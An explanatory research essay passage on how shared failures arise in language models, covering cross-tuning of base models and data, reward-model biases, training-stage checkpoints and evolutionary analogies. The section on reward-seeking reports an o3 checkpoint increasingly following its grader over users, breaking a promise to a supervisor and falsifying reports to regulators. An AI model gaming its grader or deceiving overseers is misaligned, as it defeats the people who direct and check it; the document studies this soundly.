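|---|---|
| The base had them and X1's post-training removed them | Giving A and B the post-training that X1 had |
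| A and B learned them in a round of SFT they share | Skipping that round |
| One model learned them from the other's outputs | Leaving those outputs out of its training data |
| Each model developed them separately | Changing the later training of each model |

### Crossing two bases with two sets of data

Released models rarely differ in only their base or only their training data. If one company trains base 1 on data 1 and another trains base 2 on data 2, re-analyzing those two models cannot separate the effect of the base from the effect of the data. Training the two missing combinations, base 1 on data 2 and base 2 on data 1, makes it possible to separate them.

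| Cause of the failure | Base 1, data 1 | Base 1, data 2 | Base 2, data 1 | Base 2, data 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1 | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Data 1 | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| Base 1 and data 1 in combination | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Something common to all four, such as a hard question | fails | fails | fails | fails |

The third row covers a base with a hidden disposition that only some kinds of training bring out.

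Swapping the data of two models that share a failure may not be enough to find its cause. If both companies' data cause the failure, all four combinations of base model and data will fail, just as they would if the question were hard or both base models already had the failure. The second set of data should therefore come from a model without the failure, such as X1.

Most failures are matters of degree. If $y_{ij}$ is the failure rate of base $i$ after training on data $j$, the three effects are

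$$\text{base}=\frac{y_{11}+y_{12}-y_{21}-y_{22}}{2},\quad \text{data}=\frac{y_{11}+y_{21}-y_{12}-y_{22}}{2},\quad \text{combination}=\frac{y_{11}+y_{22}-y_{12}-y_{21}}{2}$$

If the failure rates in the table are, in order, 80%, 30%, 70% and 20%, then data 1 adds 50 percentage points, base 1 adds 10, and combining them adds nothing further. In real models, the combination can matter a good deal. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) crossed ten base models with ten sets of SFT data, measured benchmark performance, and found that two sets could complement each other in one model and conflict in another.

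A failure that depends on the training data could still be convergent or borrowed. To find out which, the researcher would need to retrain again without any examples written by other models.

Each combination also needs several runs, because a random seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeating one recipe and changing only the seed. This produced about twice as much variance as the limited number of test questions did, and researchers usually report only the variance from the questions. A difference between two single runs may therefore be due entirely to the seed, rather than to the base or the data.

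### The OLMo and T5 experiment

Itzhak and colleagues used this design, which they named cross-tuning, to study cognitive biases. They trained each of two base models on the other's post-training data as well as its own. They chose OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's T5-11B because the data and recipes were public and the finished assistants had different biases. The original OLMo assistant scored −0.32 and the original T5 assistant, Flan-T5, scored 0.50 on one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

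The team trained each base separately on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and on Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks. They used three seeds for each combination, producing 12 new models, and tested these for 32 biases, 30 with 1,000 cases each. For anchoring, for example, a model had to decide what share of some equipment to allocate to a project. One prompt in each pair began with a question about whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%. A score of zero means the addition made no consistent difference, and a positive score means it moved the answers in the direction typical of people.

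Each model then had a list of 32 scores, and the team measured how far apart the lists were. They grouped the models first by base and then by data, and compared the groupings using the silhouette score. For one model this is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance from the other models in its group and $b$ its average distance from the models in the other group. The average over all models is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 when the grouping explains nothing.

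| Grouping | Silhouette | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.144 |
| By post-training data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.047 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Grouping the models by base beat at least 95% of random regroupings, but grouping them by data did not. Itzhak and colleagues then repeated the analysis with a separate score for every scenario, which gave each model 6,000 numbers. Both groupings now met the 95% threshold, with silhouette scores of 0.066 for base and 0.034 for data. A clustering algorithm that was given no information about the models' history split them into two groups that matched their bases, with two exceptions. The team concluded that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning makes smaller adjustments.

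Some biases varied widely between seeds. Across three seeds, OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, so a researcher with only the third run would have got the direction wrong. Its scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, barely changed. Averaging the three seeds helped, but the averages still correlated only moderately with the original assistants' scores, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

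The published scores also show that the biases don't all have the same origin. For three of the 32, all six runs in one group scored higher than all six in the other. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

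The first two biases follow the base model, but loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains) follows the data. That result could be luck, since random seeds alone would produce at least one such split by data among 32 biases about 7% of the time. Even so, someone who knew only that biases usually follow the base model could easily be wrong about a particular one.

Applying the three formulas to the average scores for all 32 biases gives a rough estimate of how much each factor contributes. After an allowance for variation between seeds, the base explains about twice as much of the difference between the models as the data does, and the combination of the two explains somewhat less than the data does.

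### How far the result holds

The silhouette scores are low, so both influences were fairly weak, though the base was the stronger of the two. A score of 0.104 means that a typical model was only about 10% closer to models with its own base than to models with the other base.

It is also unclear which property of the base models mattered. Itzhak and colleagues chose the fine-tuning data each model received, so that half of the design is a true intervention. But they used two existing bases, OLMo and T5, because pretraining new ones would have cost too much. These bases differ in size, architecture and pretraining data, and any of these could explain why their biases differ. Repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds doesn't separate these explanations, since there are still only two bases.

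The fine-tuning was lighter than a company's would be. The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models recovered at least 85% of the original assistants' gains on MMLU, but reproduced many of the biases much less fully. Flan-T5 scored 0.50 for belief bias, 0.90 for favouring its own group and 0.86 for status-quo bias, while the team's T5 models trained on Flan averaged 0.10, 0.19 and 0.19. If the lighter training caused this gap, the experiment probably underestimates how much post-training data can change a model.

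A second comparison avoids two of these problems. It used six models that other people had already made by fully fine-tuning Llama-2 or Mistral on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another set of conversations. The two base models have similar architectures. Grouping the models by base gave a silhouette of 0.096, compared with 0.014 for grouping by fine-tuning data and −0.001 for random grouping.

This result is encouraging but weak support. Six models can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect result could arise by chance one time in ten. The paper also lists the same source for all three Mistral models and for none of the Llama-2 models. The Mistral models may resemble each other partly because the same people trained them.

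Newer assistants may behave differently too. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports earlier findings that the human-like biases of early models tend to disappear in newer models with more post-training. None of the 12 models went through preference training or reinforcement learning, the stages where a carelessly designed reward could push separate models towards the same fault.

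### Experiments with preferences and rewards

Several other experiments include those stages. Two of them involved training reward models, which score answers so that reinforcement learning can favour the better ones, and led to nearly opposite conclusions.

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained seven base models on the same preference data, drawn from Reddit users' votes on advice. They put a phrase such as "I am a woman" in front of one copy of an answer and "I am a man" in front of another, which should make no difference to the answer's quality. Before training, the models had different preferences. Flan-T5-Large, for example, preferred "white" to "hispanic", while Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. The team dropped the smallest model because it had learned the task poorly, but after training all the others favoured "woman" over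 "man". Llama 2 7B preferred an answer that began "I am a woman" to the same answer without it 98.8% of the time.

When Kumar and colleagues trained the models on a different dataset, from Anthropic, the models came to prefer answers without such a phrase. So the shared preference changed with the data, as the convergent explanation predicts. The comparison with the untrained base models is less exact, because the team had to question them differently.

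Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that giving different base models the same training did not quickly remove a difference between them. They used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Llama tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while models built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about love and relationships. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already ranked such words differently.

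The team then trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but stopped about a third of the way through. Overcoming most of the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs of answers, and even with that many, a similar gap remained between Qwen and the other two. Christian and colleagues also used LoRA, so full training might have closed the gaps sooner. Still, their result suggests another way for a base model's bias to spread, since a developer who used a Llama reward model to train an assistant on another base might pass on some of Llama's preferences.

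Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tested the effects of ancestry, preference data and training method by training Qwen and Llama on each of two sets of preference data with each of two methods. The methods were direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model. They asked each model what someone should tell a friend about, for example, a disappointing cake, and used the answers to estimate how the model balanced being informative against being kind.

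Most differences between Qwen and Llama remained after both PPO and DPO. The exception was a measure of how much the speaker wants to seem informative rather than kind, where 1 is entirely informative. After PPO, all four combinations of base and data ended near 0.7. After DPO, Qwen was close to 1 with either dataset, while Llama was more balanced. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, so this may be a small case of a shared reward model making two bases more alike. But Murthy and colleagues started from finished assistants, so the differences between Qwen and Llama include any effects of their makers' own post-training.

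Supervised fine-tuning can influence a behaviour more than the base model does when its examples bear directly on that behaviour. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen base models on two popular datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, and asked them 550 questions about contested topics such as immigration. WildChat, in which 72% of the relevant examples were neutral, raised the smallest Llama's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Alpaca, in which 67% of such examples were supportive, raised that probability by only 0.01 and the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The other models changed in similar ways.

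Preference training on two standard datasets then changed these stances very little. Bhatia and colleagues noticed that the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets seldom took different sides, so they created pairs that did. When supportive answers were marked as better, DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer on immigration by 0.53, while PPO still had almost no effect. Preference training may therefore leave a failure unchanged because the paired answers don't differ on it.

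*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to filling the gaps in the cross-tuning experiment. It trained three true base models, Llama, Qwen and OLMo, on 11 mixtures of opinions from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. It compared SFT alone with four sequences that added DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), or both. On questions that the training data covered, every base model exaggerated the imbalance in its data, so a modest majority of one group's opinions became a larger majority in the answers. The sequence of training methods affected the size of the exaggeration more than the choice of base model did.

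In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used SFT to give Llama a political leaning and then tried to remove it. More SFT on a balanced mixture worked however strong the leaning was, but DPO on a balanced mixture left it almost unchanged. A failure that persists through retraining may therefore have come from earlier post-training rather than from the base model.

They also trained smaller models on the outputs of Llama models that had such leanings. The smaller models picked up the leanings even when the training examples contained no explicit opinion questions. Some of these smaller models had Qwen or OLMo bases, so this is experimental evidence that a model can acquire a trait from an unrelated model.

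Together, these studies suggest that post-training makes models with different bases more alike when the data or reward directly targets a behaviour. When the training signal is weak or indirect, as it probably was for most of the cognitive biases, more of the original difference remains. But the studies measured different things, and none tested whether post-training leads two assistants to give the same wrong answers to the same questions.

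The starting model matters even when the reward carries no information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an earlier and a later checkpoint of the OLMo 2 base with reinforcement learning, using the same answers and the same random rewards for both. The later checkpoint gained more on average, and its results varied more. Researchers can also alter a base without pretraining a new one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes using SFT to make a chosen response more or less likely before reinforcement learning. Researchers could use the same method to strengthen or weaken a suspected tendency to fail, then test whether a reward brings it out, though a tendency produced by SFT may not behave exactly like one learned in pretraining.

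### Re-running evolution

Biologists can run similar experiments with organisms that reproduce quickly. Richard Lenski's laboratory started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a common ancestor in 1988 and has regularly frozen samples. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally can't do. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski revived frozen samples from that population and let them evolve again. The ability reappeared only among descendants of samples from generation 20,000 or later. Earlier changes had apparently made the ability possible, much as a base model's hidden disposition might make a later failure possible.

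Biologists can use viruses to check their evolutionary trees against a known history. In 1992, David Hillis, James Bull and colleagues repeatedly divided cultures of the virus T7, so they knew how the resulting lineages were related. All five tree-building methods they tried, including parsimony, recovered the correct branching.

Five years later, Bull and colleagues grew nine lineages of another virus at high temperature and got a very different result. More than half of the 119 genetic changes that arose were identical to changes in another lineage. The same conditions had produced so many of the same changes that the tree they built from the complete genomes was wrong. The experiment shows directly that similar pressures can make separate lineages look related.

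The contrast depends on what researchers can run again, not simply on whether they study biology or AI. Nobody can repeat the evolution of Strepsiptera, the parasitic insects that the extraction test wrongly left among the flies, so biologists have to keep re-analysing the species that exist.

### Models that outsiders cannot retrain

Researchers outside the major AI companies often can't rerun the training of closed assistants such as Claude and GPT because they don't have the base models, data or reward systems. Even if a company lets them fine-tune a finished assistant, they can't change how it was made.

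Computing time limits retraining even for open models. Each OLMo run in the cross-tuning experiment took about five days on four graphics processors, and each T5 run took about ten days. If the cross-tuned models took as long as the others, the 12 runs needed about 90 days on that equipment. Once a panel of models has answered the questions, removing one and rebuilding the tree takes almost no computation.

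Comparing released models can still narrow down the possibilities. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found that misleading hints rarely swayed the base models in four of five families but often swayed the assistants made from them. In the fifth family, Qwen, the base model was easily swayed, possibly because its pretraining data included text written by earlier Qwen assistants. Gupta and colleagues point out that their comparison can't test this explanation. Testing it would require pretraining the base model again without that text.

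Outsiders can also experiment on open models as stand-ins. To investigate why Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both recommended walking to the car wash, they could train several open base models with and without a reward for short, confident answers. If the mistake became more common only with the reward, and did so in every base model, the experiment would show that such a reward can cause it. It wouldn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI had used such a reward, or that the reward caused the mistake in their models. Only those companies can retrain the two models without the suspected cause.

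## At which stage of training do shared failures appear?

Researchers can often avoid expensive retraining and find out when a failure appeared by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saved during training. Studies of open models suggest that much of the similarity in their answers becomes visible at supervised fine-tuning, although the base models already leaned towards many of the same answers. Reinforcement learning may add a different problem, a tendency to do whatever earns a high score even when users or developers want something else.

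### Testing the ancestor

The common ancestor of two AI models is a file, so if the developer has kept it, a researcher can test it directly on the items both models fail. Biologists, by contrast, have to infer the traits of the last common ancestor of bats and dolphins from living species and fossils, and a mistake in the evolutionary tree can lead to a mistake about the ancestor. The Allen Institute published the base model of Olmo 3 Think and Instruct, along with checkpoints from later stages, so anyone can run this test for a failure the two models share.

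Testing each checkpoint on the same items shows when a failure first appears, but not why. If it first appears after SFT, the training examples may have taught it, or the base model may already have had a tendency that was hidden until the model began answering questions. SFT is also usually the first stage of post-training, so any change that results just from turning a base model into an assistant will show up there.

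Base models need different prompts because they continue text and don't reliably follow instructions. A base model given the car-wash question might add a second question or carry on as if it were writing a forum post, and neither is the same mistake as recommending a walk. A fairer prompt would stop partway through an answer, at "The best way to get there is to", so the researcher could compare the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word.

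In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tried three kinds of prompt on base models from Meta, the Allen Institute and Alibaba. They collected 100 metaphors from each model on each of five topics. The plainest prompt, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", produced a wide variety of comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. The second prompt listed three familiar metaphors before the unfinished one. The third opened with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant might. Both made the answers more alike, and the assistant-style opening had the larger effect. The table gives each model's most common comparison with that opening.

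| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

Three organisations pretrained these models separately, and none of the models had been through post-training, yet all three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Finding a habit in a base model therefore shows that it came before post-training, but not that two assistants share it because of common descent. Researchers should also test unrelated base models. If those models have the habit too, similar training text is a more likely explanation.

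The result also depends heavily on the prompt. Fortier and colleagues changed the three example metaphors in it. With well-known examples (comparisons to a rollercoaster, a drug and a storm), 99% of the metaphors about time used a river or a thief. With less familiar examples, 29% did. Someone who tried only one of these prompts could have concluded that the base model had the habit or that it didn't, depending on which prompt they chose.

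Some base models may already have learned to write like an assistant. Qwen needed less prompting than the others before its answers became alike, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data may have contained more text formatted as instructions and answers.

### How the answers change from stage to stage

Fortier and colleagues could test the later stages with ordinary requests. They gave 100 open-ended requests, such as naming three instrumental songs for a rainy night, to two OLMo 3 models and two models from Tülu 3, a set of assistants built on Llama 3.1. Each checkpoint answered every request 50 times. They converted the answers into lists of numbers representing their meaning and averaged the similarity of every pair. Identical answers would score 1.

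| Model | After SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The answers were already very similar after SFT. Later stages hardly changed how the 100 requests ranked by repetitiveness of their answers, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.99 from one stage to the next. But preference training raised Tülu's scores by about 0.09, which isn't negligible. The comparison doesn't include a base model, which would have needed different prompts, so the scores can't show how much SFT contributed.

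A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret, because two quite different answers to the same request may still score fairly high. Parikh cites Schaeffer and colleagues, who re-examined an earlier study that used this kind of measure. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers crossed that study's threshold for similarity.

The scores also compare each model only with itself, but the paper's sample answers hint at what happens between models. The paper prints one metaphor about time from each of the four models after each of the three stages, and all twelve compare time to a river. Yet the OLMo 3 7B base usually compared time to a thief when given the assistant-style opening. Post-training may have made this model's answers more like those of Tülu, whose Llama base already favoured the river. This evidence is weak because it rests on single samples and slightly different prompts,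 but a convergent failure would involve this kind of change.

The One-Word Census directly compares checkpoints from three open pipelines with other models. Parikh ran each of the 96 prompts 20 times on each checkpoint and scored how unusual the answers were compared with those of the whole panel. The scores are again in bits, so a score one bit lower means the answers were twice as common.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
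|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the largest difference in all three. After SFT, the larger OLMo model's answers were about eleven times as common among the other models as the base model's answers had been. The share of its answers that matched the panel's most common answer rose from 23% to 54%.

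Part of that change came from learning to answer at all. Parikh had to sample the base models as raw text completions, and a base model that strays from the question will score as highly unusual. He therefore looked at the probabilities the models assigned to about six of the panel's most common answers in each category. The base models gave the highest probability to the panel's favourite in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% for a random choice among six. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but SFT raised the favourite's share of the total probability for those six or so answers from 44% to 58%.

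So the base models already ranked many of the common answers first, and SFT made the models give them more often. Neither study shows why the base models rank them first. Word frequency is a poor explanation, because the models' favourite answer in a category was the one most frequent in ordinary text, among all the answers they gave, in only 14 of Parikh's 96 categories. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues also found that frequency in the pretraining text was not enough to predict which answers would dominate.

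The two studies differ on the effect of preference training. In Tülu 3 8B, it made long answers noticeably more alike but made one-word answers slightly less like those of other models. Both results can be right, because a model may phrase its own answers more uniformly without choosing the same things as other models. Parikh also cites work by Liu, which found that the main loss of variety within a model happens during preference training. The stage at which a shared habit appears may therefore depend on whether the researcher measures repetition within one model or agreement between several.

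### Can fine-tuning introduce a new habit?

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify sameness but can't introduce it. To test this, they fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, which were about other topics and used none of the comparisons under study. This was enough to make the model repeat certain comparisons, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. On average, the most common comparison for a topic made up 39% of the metaphors on that topic.

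The researchers then repeated the training with one extra metaphor for each topic. When the extra metaphor used the model's existing favourite comparison, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of answers afterwards. When it used the sixth most common comparison, the range was only 1% to 12%. They also tried food metaphors, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". None of the food comparisons became common in the answers, even though the test prompt was identical to the training prompt and the model had been trained on the sandwich metaphor 14 times, once in each pass through the data.

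The model began to use the sandwich metaphor when the training data included more copies of it, five to seven among roughly 1,000 examples. This contradicts the claim that SFT can't introduce a habit. A more accurate conclusion would be that SFT needs more examples to teach unlikely answers than likely ones.

Fortier and colleagues argue that even one copy is a generous test, because models converge on many answers that never appear in their fine-tuning data. This is a good reason to think that SFT examples aren't the source of most answers that models share. But it doesn't rule out SFT creating a fault, since a real dataset might contain the same oddity thousands of times. OpenAI's models picked up their habit of mentioning goblins partly from SFT examples that mentioned them.

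The experiment also can't distinguish an answer the model never gives from one it rarely gives. If a model had a 1% chance of comparing time to a sandwich, 100 samples would include no such comparison more than a third of the time. The experiment covered only five topics, one base model and a very small dataset. Full fine-tuning gave similar results, with no food comparisons at all after one copy, but amplification wasn't universal there either. With another photograph metaphor added, the photograph's share for nostalgia was 75% instead of 79%.

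Answering "serendipity" when asked to "pick a word" may be a habit that did arrive with SFT. The 105 models in the census gave that answer 46% of the time. The OLMo 3.1 32B base never gave it in 199 tries. After SFT it was the model's most common answer, at 27 of 198 (14%). Its share then fell to 7% after preference training and 2% after reinforcement learning.

Parikh found the word in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, about one in 5,400. In the tool-use examples, an invented random-word tool returned it 21 times, more often than any other word. Those examples might be the source, but Parikh didn't retrain the model without them. The base model might also have had a small chance of saying the word, since any chance below about 1.5% could easily produce no instances in 199 tries. The smaller OLMo model and Tülu never said it in 50 tries at any stage, so the same kind of training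 doesn't always produce the same favourite.

### One base, different results

Two of the census's DeepSeek models share a base, and their scores show how much later training can matter. DeepSeek gave v3-0324 a new round of post-training, and produced v3.2 through further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe. On the scale in the table above, v3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and v3.2 scored 3.23, so v3.2's answers were on average about a third as common among other models as v3-0324's.

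Most of the gap comes from how widely v3.2's answers vary. When Parikh requested the least random answers, v3-0324 scored 1.48 and v3.2 scored 2.03, so the gap shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55. The two models' most likely answers are more alike than their usual answers. Such a difference in variation could also hide a shared failure, if one model made the mistake almost every time and its sibling only occasionally.

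A small experiment produced much greater differences from a single starting point. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the same Qwen assistant 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. The model marked each of its own answers from 0 to 9, and the mark served as the reward. Before training, it always said it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, some versions called themselves Llama-3, and one called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong describes this as mostly a toy project, but it suggests that common ancestry won't keep models alike when their rewards can drift apart, though companies' rewards presumably drift less than a model's own marks.

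### Rewards as a common pressure

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can itself produce a failure concerns reward-seeking. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores each answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model behaves as its developer intends whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

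The team therefore changed the models' beliefs by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double. The other set reversed these preferences. If both copies then follow the grader, the model is reward-seeking. The documents had to put the grader and the users in conflict, because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users wanted the same thing.

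Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of a version of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. They used three such choices of coding style and 14 coding tests. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader when the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

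Another test looked at an actual failure, breaking a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. In one condition, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, they said that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

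| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It grew similarly on a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators. The absolute rates are harder to interpret because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty in general.

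This run shows a tendency growing in one model, so it doesn't show whether two models converge. Højmark and colleagues also provide a little evidence on convergence, from versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 that other researchers had trained to cheat for higher rewards. This training moved both models in the same direction on one choice of coding style. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi.

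The effect may not appear in every model that goes through reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways, including their training, to say why. Outsiders can't examine o3's training, but they could vary Olmo's to see whether the effect ever appears.

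Theory gives reasons to expect reward-seeking in some models. A trick that works on one kind of task earns rewards only there, but working out what the grader rewards can help on almost any task. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to explore the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In this mathematical model, reward-seeking can dominate even if it starts out rare, as long as training is diverse enough.

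Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo and its coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have tested it on real training pipelines. Developers could measure these pressures in two separate models to check whether the same pressure had made a failure more common in both.

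Another approach borrows from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, to track traits that spread even though the reward doesn't target them. In its simplest form, without any changes that arise during copying, the equation is

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, $w$ is how strongly training reinforces the answer, and the bars mark averages. The trait becomes more common if training tends to reinforce answers with it more than answers without it, whatever the reason for the reward.

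Suppose that 10% of a model's answers contain a certain mistake, and that training reinforces those answers 1.5 times as strongly as the others. After one round, the mistake appears in 14.3% of answers. Now suppose that developers apply the same reward to models built on different base models.

| Share of answers with the mistake at the start | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | over 99% |
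| 0.1% | 5% | over 99% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

After 10 rounds, the first two models look very different, and a researcher might attribute the failure to the first model's base. After 30 rounds, they look the same, and the reward seems to be responsible, although both the base and the reward mattered throughout. The failure never appears in the last model because selection alone can't increase a failure rate of zero. Real training also changes a model's weights in ways that can produce new kinds of answer, so a rate of exactly zero is probably rare.

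*Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, also examines how the result of reinforcement learning depends on the model's starting point. It illustrates a "rich-get-richer" effect, among other ideas. Geodesic is particularly interested in the state of a model just before heavy reinforcement learning, because pretraining and SFT have by then shaped the tendencies that rewards will act on.

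### Hidden tendencies and visible failures

A table of failure items records only expressed failures, which are the ones that show up in the answers. It doesn't record latent dispositions, which are tendencies to fail that appear only under some conditions. In the promise test, when the checkpoints had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 9% of the time and the early one 24%. A researcher who tested only that condition would have thought that training had reduced the problem.

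Reading the models' written reasoning might not have revealed the change. On tests for reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of their transcripts. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on a belief without stating it.

The same distinction applies to a base model. If it fails an item only after an assistant-style opening, or gives the wrong answer a high probability without usually choosing it, it had the disposition before SFT. If it passes under every prompt the researcher tries and the failure appears after SFT, the SFT examples probably introduced the failure, though an untried prompt might have brought it out in the base model. A failure can also disappear later in training, as "serendipity" nearly did, so testing only the base model and the finished assistant could miss the stage where it was strongest.

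If two assistants have different bases, the researcher should test both bases. If neither base shows any sign of the failure and it appears in both models at the same later stage, similar post-training becomes the leading explanation, provided neither model learned from the other's outputs. If both bases show the failure, the assistants probably didn't acquire it in post-training, but they can't have inherited it from a common base either. The metaphors for doubt and language are an example of a failure found in both bases.

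So far, researchers have traced mainly harmless habits to a stage of training, such as comparing doubt to a shadow. A wrong answer might behave differently because later training, which often rewards correct answers, could remove it. The promise test measures a real failure, but its checkpoints all come from one model. To find out when a shared error appears, researchers would have to test two models at every stage of training on questions with known answers, and record which wrong answers each checkpoint gives.

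## Where does the comparison between models and species break down?

An evolutionary tree gives each lineage a single parent. To trust a tree built from traits, biologists must also assume that most similarities come from descent, that traits don't change because people study them, and that the species being compared stay the same from one analysis to the next. AI models can break all of these assumptions. Some differences between models and species help researchers, such as being able to study surviving ancestors and retrain models, but they don't make a tree built from failures more accurate.

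### Models with more than one parent

Developers mix lineages mainly through distillation and weight merging. In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs. In weight merging, a developer combines the weights of two models, for example by averaging them, with no further training. Ritch (2026) concludes in *Spanner* that the lineages of language models are not trees. The family graphs that Laufer and colleagues drew are trees only where nobody had merged models.

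Ritch uses only the weights of two models to measure how far apart they are. The distance is an angle, close to 0 for near-copies and about 1.57 radians (a right angle) for models trained independently. The table lists it alongside the distance given by PhyloLM, Yax and colleagues' method, which uses only the models' answers. All the figures are medians.

| Pair of models | Distance by weights | Distance by answers |
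|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model and its parent | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Merged model and one of its parents | 0.146 | 0.219 |
| Student and the base it started from | 0.478 | 0.523 |
| Student and its teacher | 1.568 | 0.987 |
| The student's base and the teacher | 1.568 | 0.796 |
| Unrelated models from the same lab | 1.568 | 0.779 |
| Unrelated models from different labs | 1.568 | 1.159 |

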